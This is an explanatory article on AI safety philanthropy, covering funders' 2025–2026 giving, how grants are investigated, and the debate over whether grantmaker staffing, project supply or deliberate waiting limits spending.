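# Grantmaker staffing and grantee absorptive capacity as limits on AI safety spending

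## Who funds AI safety and what can slow their spending

AI safety is research, policy work and training aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Governments and AI companies pay for some of it, but many independent organizations rely on a few philanthropic funders. Much of these funders' money comes from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. For years these donors have held far more money than they have given away, and people in the field disagree about why. Some blame a shortage of grantmakers, who find, examine and recommend grants for a funder. Others think AI safety organizations could not have used much more money well, or that funders held back because they expected powerful AI to arrive late.

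### The funders and their totals

Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public, keeps a running tally of AI safety funding. The table shows the figures from its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) as of November 1, 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | A staff member's statement of plans |
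| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate from grants in preparation |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target in hiring materials, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Upper end of its plan for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | A target in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million | Recommendations from its main 2026 round |
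| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | About $15 million | $40 million | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | Almost nothing | $11 million | Ten months of grants, extended to a year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | About $10 million | A €50 million pledge spread over three to seven years |
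| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Ten months of donations, extended to a year |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and its successor | $1.2 million | $4 million | Money left when the LTFF closed |

The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 70 percent of the 2025 total and a little over half of the 2026 total. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. It directed over $1 billion across all of them in 2025, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

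The other funders work in different ways. Longview advises wealthy donors, recommends grants to them, and runs its own pooled funds. SFF organizes grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2026 Moskovitz joined as a second donor and supplied $29 million of the main round, so two of the larger rows in the table include his money. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also gives to animal welfare. AISTOF pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps. The LTFF made small grants to individuals and new projects, about $5–6 million a year through 2024, then shrank sharply and closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy.

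Even the 2025 figures vary by source. For Coefficient Giving, Manifund added up two public grant lists, one for AI ($324 million) and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks ($85 million). Coefficient Giving counts differently. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Longview reported directing over $50 million in 2025, a staff member later put the figure above $60 million, and an August 2026 job posting gave over $75 million for all its causes combined.

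Forecasts are even less reliable. SFF expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14–28 million and ended up recommending $63 million. The numbers are accurate enough to show that giving is on course to roughly triple in a year, but too rough to rank the funders in the middle of the table.

### Money held, committed and spent

Money held is wealth a donor intends to give away, often company shares. Money committed is money a funder has promised, whether in a broad public pledge or in a signed agreement with a grantee. Money spent has left the funder's account, though the grantee may take years to use it.

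The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI, illustrates the gap between pledging money and paying it out. In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the next year and to build up its capacity as a funder (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). It described part of that sum as early investment toward a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience, its term for helping society withstand the risks of AI. By late September it had approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million across all its programs, including medicine, according to an Inside Philanthropy report that Manifund cites. For AI resilience, the Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants, but by November 1 it had not published a list of them.

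Multi-year grants create a similar gap. Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. If Coefficient Giving counts such grants in full when it approves them, part of its billion dollars for 2026 will go unspent until 2027 or later.

### Capacity, room for funding and the bar

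Grantmaking capacity is how much sound grant investigation a funder's staff can do in a year. The funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which the funder will make a grant. Room for more funding is how much more money a particular organization could use productively now. Absorptive capacity is how much more money an organization or a whole field can spend in a given period before further spending falls below the funder's bar.

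Suppose a funder has $100 million to give this year, and the field consists of twenty similar labs. Each lab could spend its first extra $1 million on three excellent researchers, its second on three good ones, and its third on three who would do some useful work. The funder values these at 15, 11 and 6 units of good per dollar, and it only makes grants worth at least 10. It would therefore fund up to $2 million at each lab, so the field's absorptive capacity is $40 million. But the funder has five investigators, each of whom can examine two labs a year, so it examines ten labs and gives away $20 million.

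Doubling the staff would double the giving. After that, hiring another investigator would not increase giving, and $60 million would remain unspent until the labs grew or someone founded new ones. If the funder instead lowered its bar to 5, the original five investigators would grant $30 million, though the last $10 million would do less good per dollar.

Funders do change their funding thresholds. In 2026 the charity evaluator GiveWell lowered its threshold from eight times its benchmark to six, and Coefficient Giving lowered its threshold from 2,000 times its own benchmark to 1,000, according to the essay *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026).

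An exchange in May 2026 shows all these ideas at work in AI safety. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruiting post for a grantmaking team at Coefficient Giving, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that having one fewer grantmaker usually meant millions of dollars sat in an account for another year. The writer Scott Alexander commented that he found this hard to believe, and named five established organizations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use. If money was plentiful and such groups were easy to name, why did they still lack funds?

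Muehlhauser would not discuss particular groups but gave four general reasons for the gap. An organization may want money from other donors so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient Giving. Its extra spending may do some good but fall short of Coefficient Giving's bar. It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and the staff cannot recheck every grantee every few months. Or it may be waiting in the queue. Only the last two reasons stem from a shortage of investigators, so even by this recruiter's account, staffing explains just part of the gap.

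### The argument over money, talent and vetting

Effective altruists had argued about such shortages for a decade. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization, recalled that around 2012 the movement had interested people but hardly any money. By 2015 he thought talent was the greater shortage. In 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), he defined a cause as constrained by a type of talent if hiring one more worker of that type would bring much more progress than donating the worker's salary. AI safety was one of his examples. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research, Open Philanthropy had added the $1 million it thought necessary to cover the remaining high-quality proposals, and other rich donors saw too few researchers to fund. Many readers took this to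 mean that any able person could easily find a job. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018) clarified that fields lack particular skills, and that an organization with enough money and recruits may still be unable to hire because its managers have no time to take anyone on.

Spending may have been limited by the difficulty of matching money with willing people. Toon Alfrink (2019), in *EA is vetting-constrained*, estimated that 10 to 20 young organizations were ready to grow but could not get funding. One startup had approached at least four grantmaking organizations. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December and then until after the holidays. Alfrink acknowledged that the funders might have high standards but suspected that they lacked the staff to check whether applicants met them. Grantmakers who replied agreed only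 in part. The manager of a fund for movement-building projects had received fewer applications than expected, funded about a quarter of them and found about half clearly below the bar. The manager thought more outreach and mentoring would help more than extra vetting. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker reported that the easy grants were gone and that each remaining one took more work to find, check or reshape. If so, a field with few good proposals may need more grantmakers to find and improve them.

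The available money then grew faster than people could find ways to spend it. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruist causes of all kinds and were giving about $420 million a year. Since 2015, the committed funds had grown by about 37 percent a year and giving by 21 percent. Todd used "semi-made-up numbers" to illustrate what he called a funding overhang. In 2015, $10 billion could have yielded $200 million a year forever, while employing 30 percent of the movement's 2,500 people at $100,000 each would have cost $75 million, leaving $125 million unused. With $50 billion and 7,500 people in 2021, the unused income came to $775 million. This calculation treats salaries for committed members as the only use of the money. Much of the $46 billion was also insecure, since $16.5 billion of it belonged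 to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed the next year. Todd had doubts about the term "funding overhang" within months. In 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism* (2021), he said that it made fundraising sound easy, when plenty of money was available only for projects that met a very high standard.

### Four possible causes of slow spending

That debate covered people, projects and vetting. Two other possible causes, a decision to wait and limits on the money itself, received less attention. Each cause needs a different remedy, and applying the wrong one wastes time or money.

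Funders with too few investigators can hire more, examine each grant more quickly, or let outsiders make some of the decisions. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving said staff time was the main limit on its impact. It was also recruiting, which gave it a reason to stress the point.

Hiring investigators helps much less if good uses of money are scarce. Todd said in 2021 that many effective altruist projects, including 80,000 Hours, would struggle to spend more than $10 million a year effectively. In that case, the remedy is to train managers, recruit founders and fund organizations early enough for them to grow, since faster approvals would mostly push money into weaker projects. Muehlhauser thinks the shortages of grantmakers and of good projects partly overlap, because a grantmaker with time to spare can search for founders and help them start the missing organizations. Knowing how well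 that works would help decide between the first two explanations.

A funder may also choose to wait. In 2015, transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, seemed decades away to many people. A funder who believes that can reasonably invest the money, learn which projects succeed and spend more later, but one who expects transformative AI within three years can't reasonably wait. If a funder is waiting, its small staff is a result of that plan and isn't what limits its spending. Such a funder would spend faster if it came to expect transformative AI sooner. Coefficient Giving gives shorter timelines as one reason for its growth in 2026.

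Finally, the money may not be available when a funder wants it. Donors hold much of their wealth in shares that can crash, or that they cannot sell quickly without driving down the price. Funders can reduce this risk by selling earlier, spreading their investments and bringing in new donors. The collapse of FTX is the extreme case. More recently, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next large increase in AI safety funding depended on AI companies listing their shares.

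These causes can be hard to tell apart even when a funder explains its decisions. Open Philanthropy's giving across all cause areas rose from about $30 million a year in 2014–2015 to $200–300 million by 2017. 80,000 Hours reported that Open Philanthropy then deliberately held its giving steady for several years to evaluate its progress and build up staff before growing again. A shortage of staff was one reason it chose to wait, but a funder in more of a hurry might have hired faster or accepted rougher investigations in the meantime.

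## How a grant is investigated and how much one investigator can handle

How much money a funder's staff can grant depends on how many hours each grant takes and how large the grants are. Coefficient Giving has described its procedure in detail, and several of its grantmakers have written about how they spend their time. These accounts, combined with figures on staff and giving, allow a rough estimate of how much money one investigator can grant in a year.

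### From first contact to payment

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator identifies a promising person or organization and talks with them about their work and what they might want funded. If the idea still looks good, the investigator writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. The two agree on the main open questions before anyone asks the applicant for detailed information. Investigators often skip this step for renewals of similar size and for proposals that came in through an open application.

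People who answer a request for proposals (RFP), a public call for applications on stated subjects, go through a different screening. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance asked first for an expression of interest that should take no more than an hour to write. Staff mainly considered the applicant's track record and strategic judgment, and whether the project could plausibly reduce catastrophic risk. Applicants who passed spent another two to six hours on a full proposal. Staff then decided whether to open an investigation.

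The investigator examines the plan, the obstacles the applicant expects, and what the applicant would do with grants of different sizes. *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine 2019) also lists the quality of the grantee's leadership, the cost-effectiveness of the grant, and predictions about how it will turn out. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that investigators often know the other people in their field well, so it requires them to disclose personal and financial ties to applicants. A typical investigation lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time. Complex and multi-year grants usually take four to six months. An earlier Open Philanthropy description of the process allowed for investigations of a week or less when the sum was small, the project was urgent, or the staff knew the organization well.

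Investigators also change the projects they fund. Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, described asking applicants to expand one line of work and shrink another, to hire for a role they had not considered, or to accept that the second half of the money would depend on meeting milestones. Mendel (2025), in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, described a researcher who asked for $10,000 for computing. Mendel encouraged bigger plans and, after several conversations, gave the researcher and a colleague $1 million. The two later founded Theorem, a startup that works on mathematically proving that software behaves as intended. Mendel was recruiting and had reason to pick a flattering case, though the founders agreed that they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant.

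Next the investigator writes up the case for the grant, and senior staff usually decide within a week or two. In 2016, every ordinary grant at Open Philanthropy needed approval from its president, Cari Tuna, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. A rule published in 2017 gave more freedom to the program officers, who led each subject area. Tuna and Karnofsky had to understand and support the case for at least half of each officer's grantmaking. Up to 40 percent could go to grants that Tuna and Karnofsky could imagine supporting if they knew more, and the officer could spend the last 10 percent with only basic checks. By September 2026, a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the investigator, according to Coefficient Giving.

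A separate grants team then decides how to structure the payment, carries out legal checks and formally recommends the grant to the foundation or fund that will pay it. In 2024, the median time from approval to payment ranged from 22 days for individuals and American nonprofits to 76 days for universities abroad. Over 99.5 percent of grants that reach this stage receive funding, so the checks rarely stop a grant. Hiring more investigators would do little to shorten the checks.

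After payment, the investigator usually checks on progress about every six months. When the grant is about to run out, the investigator opens a new investigation, which focuses on what the grantee has achieved since the last one.

### Renewals, applications and new projects

Grantmakers distinguish between passive grantmaking, or evaluating proposals that applicants send in, and active grantmaking, or identifying a gap, designing a project to fill it and recruiting someone to run it. Renewals usually take the least work per dollar because the investigator already knows the organization and a successful grantee often asks for more money than before. Some renewals still take a long time because the investigator uses them to help the grantee grow. One Coefficient Giving grantmaker gave the example of a colleague who worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of pressing problems in information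 security and on new programs to address them.

Passive grantmaking includes the time spent preparing the request for proposals (RFP) and the time spent on proposals that the funder rejects. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a placement with Mendel for research trainees, writing a section of an RFP usually requires a long literature review and opinions from many outsiders.

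Active grantmaking takes the most labor. The grantmaker has to study a problem, interview experts, work out what kind of organization could help and persuade somebody to run it. Any of these steps can fail after weeks of work. Coefficient Giving's post *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* advertised for recruiters whose whole job would be to help its program teams find founders. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that creating new grantees takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing grants or reviewing applications. He said his team had dozens of projects it wanted someone to start, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more outside auditors.

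None of these funders has published hours for each kind of grant, but an example with invented numbers shows how much the mix of grants could matter. Suppose an investigator has 1,200 hours a year for grants. If a $2 million renewal takes 40 hours, the investigator could complete 30 renewals and move $60 million. If each successful $1 million application takes 120 hours, including time spent on rejected ones, the total falls to $10 million. If founding a $2 million organization takes 400 hours, it falls to $6 million. A funder that shifts its staff toward active grantmaking will therefore move less money per investigator and seem less productive, even if the new organizations are worth the effort.

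### Dollars per investigator

The same reasoning gives a general formula:

Dollars per year = investigators × working hours × share of time spent on grants ÷ hours per grant × average grant size

Coefficient Giving's public lists show 226 AI safety grants in 2025, worth about $400 million, or an average of $1.8 million each. Manifund estimated that about 30 of Coefficient Giving's grant staff focused on AI safety, which works out to seven or eight grants and about $13 million per person. In a spring 2026 hiring post, Coefficient Giving gave a similar figure of more than $10 million per grantmaker for its global catastrophic risk teams.

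The formula also gives a rough estimate of the missing term, hours per grant. Hazell guessed that a third of his time at Coefficient Giving went to other work, such as advising grantees, writing strategy memos and hiring. If the 30 staff each worked 1,800 hours a year and spent two-thirds of that time on grants, they had 36,000 hours for 226 grants, or about 160 hours (four working weeks) per grant. That figure includes time spent on rejected proposals and searches that came to nothing, so investigating a successful grant probably took less.

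The money moved per person depends heavily on which people one counts, as these 2025 figures show.

| Funder or team | Money | Grants | Average grant | People counted | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety grant staff | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million | 30 | $13 million |
| Coefficient Giving, with a share of support staff | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million | 70 | $6 million |
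| Coefficient Giving, technical team only | Over $140 million | No figure | No figure | 3 | Over $47 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $390,000 | 8 | $4 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 | 1 | $6 million |

The count of 70 includes part of the staff in operations, communications and donor relations. Grantmaking requires these staff, but hiring another investigator doesn't require a proportional increase in all of them. The $13 million figure is therefore a better guide to what another investigator might add, at least if they do similar work.

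The technical team's high figure leaves out some of the labor. On large grants, Mendel often worked with a generalist who checked matters such as whether the organization had a healthy board. But the team grew to three investigators during the year, so dividing by three understates what each person moved in a full year of work.

The two smaller funders rely on people the table doesn't count. At SFF, part-time recommenders judge the applications. Manifund handled 234 grants with one full-time equivalent because donors and regrantors (outside individuals with their own budgets) choose what to fund. Its grants were also about one-seventieth the size of Coefficient Giving's, so their total was small despite their number.

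Dollars per person are also a poor measure of how much good an investigator does. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has described a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS. The program started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and now trains around 100 people at a time. MATS reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. An investigator trying to move as much money as possible would have had little reason to consider the grant.

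### What $1 billion a year requires

If grants had stayed at their 2025 average size and taken as long to investigate, giving $1 billion would have required about 565 grants and 75 investigators. A staff of 30 would have had to move about $33 million each to reach the same total. Coefficient Giving's spring 2026 hiring round sought at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists, some for biosecurity. Even if all ten had worked on AI safety grants, they would have enlarged a staff of 30 by only a third.

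Much of the increase seems to have come from larger grants. Coefficient Giving said in September 2026 that most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks dated from that year. The largest was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant and those to Redwood Research and Epoch AI total almost $300 million. At the 2025 average grant size, that sum would have taken about 170 grants, more than 22 people's work for a year. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than it reported for all of 2025.

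Larger grants take more hours to investigate, but the hours don't rise in proportion to the money. Legal and administrative costs also depend largely on the number of grants. A shortage of investigators therefore limits funding for many small projects much more than it limits a funder's total spending. A funder short of staff can still give away a great deal if it knows a few organizations that can use tens of millions of dollars well.

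Hazell estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants full-time, or 70 to 90 including program leaders, advisers and people in adjacent jobs. He said he had low confidence in the narrower estimate, which took him 20 minutes to produce. Dividing Manifund's totals for the whole field by that estimate gives about $10–19 million per grantmaker in 2025 and $31–62 million in 2026. Even the lower figure for 2026 is more than twice what Coefficient Giving's grant staff moved per person in 2025.

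### Proposals left waiting

Hazell offered more direct evidence that good projects are going without money, which a high ratio of dollars to staff doesn't prove. At Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly above the funding bar rejected outright or left in the queue too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He also described a stream of ideas for active grantmaking that the staff never seriously explored. He was encouraging readers to consider becoming grantmakers, but he had already left Coefficient Giving for another funder, the Astralis Foundation. In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, which also promotes the career, 80,000 Hours reports hearing from other major funders that staff capacity limits their giving.

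Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of capacity had held back its technical AI safety grants too much over the previous year or two. But when the team looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised at how few excellent projects were ready to fund. Grantmakers can respond to such a shortage by prompting better proposals, which Mendel says takes up most of his time.

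In October 2024, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance carried a notice that strong applications had overwhelmed its staff. Open Philanthropy kept the call open but raised the standard for further investigation, telling applicants that it would now reject some proposals it would previously have taken forward. It also described AI governance as "still very funding-constrained" and said that some proposals the staff liked would get no money, so a lack of investigators was only part of the reason good applications failed.

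Coefficient Giving closed the RFP on January 25, 2026, saying it wanted to spend more staff time finding and filling critical gaps itself. Muehlhauser, who leads its AI governance and policy team, explained in May that important gaps had attracted no good applications, and that his team had grown more concerned about them as it came to expect transformative AI sooner. He would have preferred to have enough staff to keep the RFP open as well.

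This is good evidence that his team was short of staff, since it gave up one useful activity to do another. It also suggests he thought an hour spent creating a new organization was worth more than one spent on the next application. If he was right, the value of hiring more grantmakers depends largely on how well active grantmaking works.

### The ratio of grantmakers to safety workers

In the discussion under Muehlhauser's post, Marcus Abramovitch questioned whether the field needed more grantmakers. He extrapolated from earlier estimates that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety. Using a figure of 50 grantmakers from Hazell's range, he calculated that there were 28 workers per grantmaker, or only about three organizations if the average one has ten employees. Many of the 1,400 also work for AI companies or governments and don't depend on grants, and renewals for established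 groups should be quick. Abramovitch expected one grantmaker to handle much more. Another commenter thought the ratio of grantmakers to specialists looked rather low compared with fields such as space technology, where funders have to evaluate 75-page technical applications.

A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posted as "cb" replied to Abramovitch, in a personal capacity, that 1,400 was probably too low. The grantmaker said the comparison should include everyone who could work on AI safety if they had funding, not just current workers, because grantmakers also try to bring new people into the field. The grantmaker added that starting organizations takes a lot of time and that Coefficient Giving found it harder to evaluate or create opportunities than to find money for them.

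Abramovitch was not convinced. He argued that the ratio of grantmakers to workers must be informative, because if there were one grantmaker for every worker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do the work themselves. He added that counting everyone who might enter the field could justify almost any number of grantmakers, because nearly anyone might enter it. And if money was plentiful but good projects were scarce, he suggested, perhaps grantmakers should leave to run projects.

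The spending plans support cb on the narrower point. If funders give about $1.85 billion in 2026, that is roughly $1.3 million for each of Abramovitch's 1,400 workers, including those who need no grants. Some of the money will pay for computing or for work in later years, but spending on this scale still implies a much larger field, so the number of people already in it is a poor guide to how much work grantmakers have to do.

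His last point is harder to answer. A person able to identify a missing organization, plan it and recruit its founder might also be able to run it. A commenter named Buhl, who had done some work helping to launch new projects, thought starting one project generally achieves more than persuading others to start two. A vision is hard to pass on, and most people talented enough to carry it out are already doing something comparably useful. A grantmaker can support many more projects than a founder can run, but this matters less if most of them would have happened anyway.

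### Investigating less

Buhl also asked why Coefficient Giving wanted more grantmakers when it could investigate each grant less rigorously. Under the formula, halving the hours per grant increases throughput as much as doubling the staff. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that deeper investigation used up scarce staff time and could leave grantees unable to plan. Its guidelines called for more work on larger and riskier grants, and it expected to investigate less as it came to trust an investigator's judgment.

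Whether a quicker investigation is better depends on the queue of proposals and the consequences of a mistake. Suppose an investigator with 1,200 hours has 30 proposals waiting, each for $1 million. Half would do 15 units of good per dollar and half would do 5. The funder's bar is 10 units per dollar, which is what it expects to get if it saves the money for later. A 160-hour investigation always classifies a proposal correctly, while a 40-hour one does so four times out of five.

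The thorough investigator reviews seven or eight proposals and funds about four good ones, a gain of roughly 19 million units over saving the money. The quick investigator reviews all 30 and funds 12 good proposals and three weak ones. The good grants gain 60 million units and the weak ones lose 15 million, for a net gain of 45 million. The quick investigator's advantage would disappear if the weak projects did active harm of about 4 units per dollar. It would also disappear if only seven proposals were waiting, since the thorough investigator would have time to review them all.

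Hazell replied to Buhl in June 2026 that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were demanding less rigorous investigations than a year earlier. By September, Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations and removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its bar. It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner starting an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after their first conversation. Approvals like this weaken the claim that only new staff could have sped up giving, although Coefficient Giving still called staff time its main constraint after making the changes.

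Funders could save some time without knowing less about each grant. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the announcement of a shared information service for funders, says that each funder has to piece together the same facts about an organization. *What's wrong with grantmaking* suggests evaluating projects separately from people. Specialists would identify gaps and design projects in advance, so a grantmaker would only have to judge whether an applicant could carry out the plan. Expertise also saves time. A colleague of Mendel's wrote that Mendel could assess proposals in his specialties faster than the colleague could, and was more comfortable defending them to others.

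Faster checking helps much less with active grantmaking, where most of the time goes into developing ideas and finding people. Muehlhauser expected that probably most of the staff time his team gained from the 2026 hiring round would go into active grantmaking and the strategy behind it. Aaron Scher, another commenter, therefore thought the case for hiring depended on whether active grantmaking succeeds. He suspected it was very hard, and he wanted much more evidence before accepting that funders needed more staff, since almost every organization thinks it needs more. Grantmakers have answered such doubts mainly with examples like Theorem and MATS. Hazell said many of the most impressive successes he knew of were too sensitive to discuss. A stronger test would compare the hours spent on all attempts to start organizations, including the failures, with what the surviving organizations achieved.

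## Why funders struggle to hire grantmakers

A grantmaker's salary is small compared with the money they move. If Coefficient Giving pays an investigator $200,000 a year to move $13 million, its 2025 average, the salary adds about 1.5 percent to the cost of the grants. The organization can easily afford more investigators and has been trying to hire them for years. But Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that it routinely ended hiring rounds with fewer hires than planned.

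### Hiring at Open Philanthropy

Part of the shortage goes back to departures and delays at Coefficient Giving when it was called Open Philanthropy. Three of its technical AI safety grantmakers left for other jobs in 2021. Two colleagues then divided the grants between them until they too moved to other work (Cotra 2023, *New roles on my team*). Ajeya Cotra, previously a researcher there, took over in late 2022 and spent her first months on emergency grants to projects that had lost money when FTX collapsed. Until October 2023, she was the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical AI safety grants.

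Muehlhauser had led his AI governance team's work since about 2019, but he was slow to expand the team because the strategy kept changing and he worried that new staff might lose their jobs when it changed again. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session with its staff, he called this a mistake and said he wished he had started expanding the team by 2021. By 2022 he had time for almost none of the work that needed doing. He then hired three people, including Julian Hazell, through private hiring rounds, but in October 2023 the team was still constantly turning down opportunities.

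In September 2023, Open Philanthropy opened a public hiring round for more than 20 positions on its teams working on global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy (2023) thought it was probably allocating tens of millions of dollars in ways that more hours of work could improve. Three weeks into the round, the technical AI safety team had 53 applicants across all its roles, and the governance team had about twice as many. More people tend to apply near the deadline, which Open Philanthropy extended from November 9 to November 27.

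Open Philanthropy's giving did not depend only on how many staff it had. Cotra estimated that it recommended about $25 million for technical AI safety in 2022 and a similar amount in the first ten months of 2023. That was considerably more than in the several years before, when more people worked on these grants. But two years later, Jake Mendel reported that the technical team had tripled in size over the previous year and that its giving had more than tripled from $40 million, with no clear fall in quality. More investigators probably helped, but the supply of good projects was growing too.

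Staff numbers across all the teams working on catastrophic risks have grown steadily but not fast. Hazell estimated from archived staff lists that the number of program staff rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or about 26 to 36 percent a year. By comparison, Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments more than doubled in 2025 alone.

### Why researchers seldom apply

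In late 2025, Mendel said that when Open Philanthropy offered him his job about a year earlier, he learned that he was the only candidate it was still considering and that it had nobody else to ask if he declined. His team now wanted to hire three or four technical grantmakers, and he doubted it would find enough people who met its standard. He was recruiting at the time, but his colleagues had described similar experiences in 2023.

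Mendel thought the main problem was that fewer people applied than outsiders might expect. His team looked for people who could succeed as researchers, but most such people want to keep doing research. Knowing the field and the people in it also helps, but those who do are usually settled in their jobs. Some strong researchers who apply lack other qualities the work requires. *What's wrong with grantmaking* similarly argues that people who can identify what the field needs tend to hold influential positions already and are rarely willing to leave.

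Grantmaking also offers researchers fewer of the usual ways to advance a career. Mendel did not expect to author any papers in the foreseeable future. 80,000 Hours warns that a grantmaker's successes are hard for outsiders to see and that the experience may count for little outside AI safety. Grantmakers also have to reject people, sometimes friends or former colleagues, and deal with applicants who have a strong incentive to flatter or mislead them. Still, Mendel found the work more fun than he had expected, and Cotra said she had found research more stressful than grantmaking.

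Disagreement about the research keeps some people away. An independent alignment researcher who commented on Cotra's 2023 post felt helpless at the idea of applying. The researcher's view of the problem was close to that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards alignment as extremely hard, and they did not expect Open Philanthropy's leaders to share it. Cotra's team badly needed technical knowledge, but people who have it may see little point in joining a funder whose priorities seem wrong to them.

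### The hiring bar

Even when people apply, funders often decide that too few of them are good enough. Eli Rose, who worked on Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team, said in the Open Philanthropy session that without the top one to three candidates in past hiring rounds, the team would often have hired nobody. A colleague who had run about four rounds agreed. Rose had also seen rounds end without a hire and guessed, without much confidence, that the hiring bar had been somewhat too high.

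Funders set a high bar partly because a bad grantmaker can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. Hazell compared the job with research, where a manager can review a paper before it is released. Judging a grant recommendation may require knowledge of the applicant and the field that only the investigator has, so a busy manager must either repeat much of the investigation or trust the result. Funders are therefore slow to hire and to let new staff work independently.

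Funders also struggle to predict who will be good at the job. Researchers publish their work, so newcomers can learn from it and employers can judge candidates by it. Grantmakers keep most of their reasoning in internal memos and comments on private documents, partly because it includes frank opinions about people, so outsiders have little to study and even experienced grantmakers may have little to show a new employer. Open Philanthropy relied heavily on anonymized work tests and interviews instead. Its hiring process often took two to three months, and candidates complained about the length.

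Applicants find it hard to reconcile this selectiveness with talk of a shortage. In May 2026, Muehlhauser announced that Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline because it had too few applications. The same round received more than 1,500 applications, according to the rejection email that a commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* later posted. Coefficient Giving wanted to hire at least ten people. If it hired ten, it accepted fewer than one applicant in 150.

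The commenter accused AI safety organizations of urging people to apply if they had any doubt about their suitability, then rejecting them for lacking experience the organizations had wanted all along. The commenter argued that an organization is playing status games if it leaves an important job open when it has even one qualified applicant. Scott Alexander complained more mildly that he had seen organizations plead for people and then turn away thousands of smart applicants, so he had stopped encouraging friends who seemed suitable to apply.

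Funders can receive many applications and still face a shortage if few of the applicants are suitable. The rejection email described strong candidates as people who had prior exposure to AI safety, biosecurity or a neighboring field, had good ideas for projects to fund, and could reason carefully about uncertain outcomes. The commenter conceded that many applications probably came from people who knew nothing about the subject and had used AI to write them, but still thought that each job must attract at least ten qualified people. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because Coefficient Giving has not published how many applicants came close to meeting its hiring standard.

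Several commenters asked why the funder didn't hire the runner-up. Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes did, but that it would not hire anyone below its standard, in part because managers' time was scarce and valuable. Mendel said his team would probably accept a slightly lower standard than before. He feared that lowering it a lot would cause diffuse, long-term harm, but acknowledged that the team might be making the wrong trade-off.

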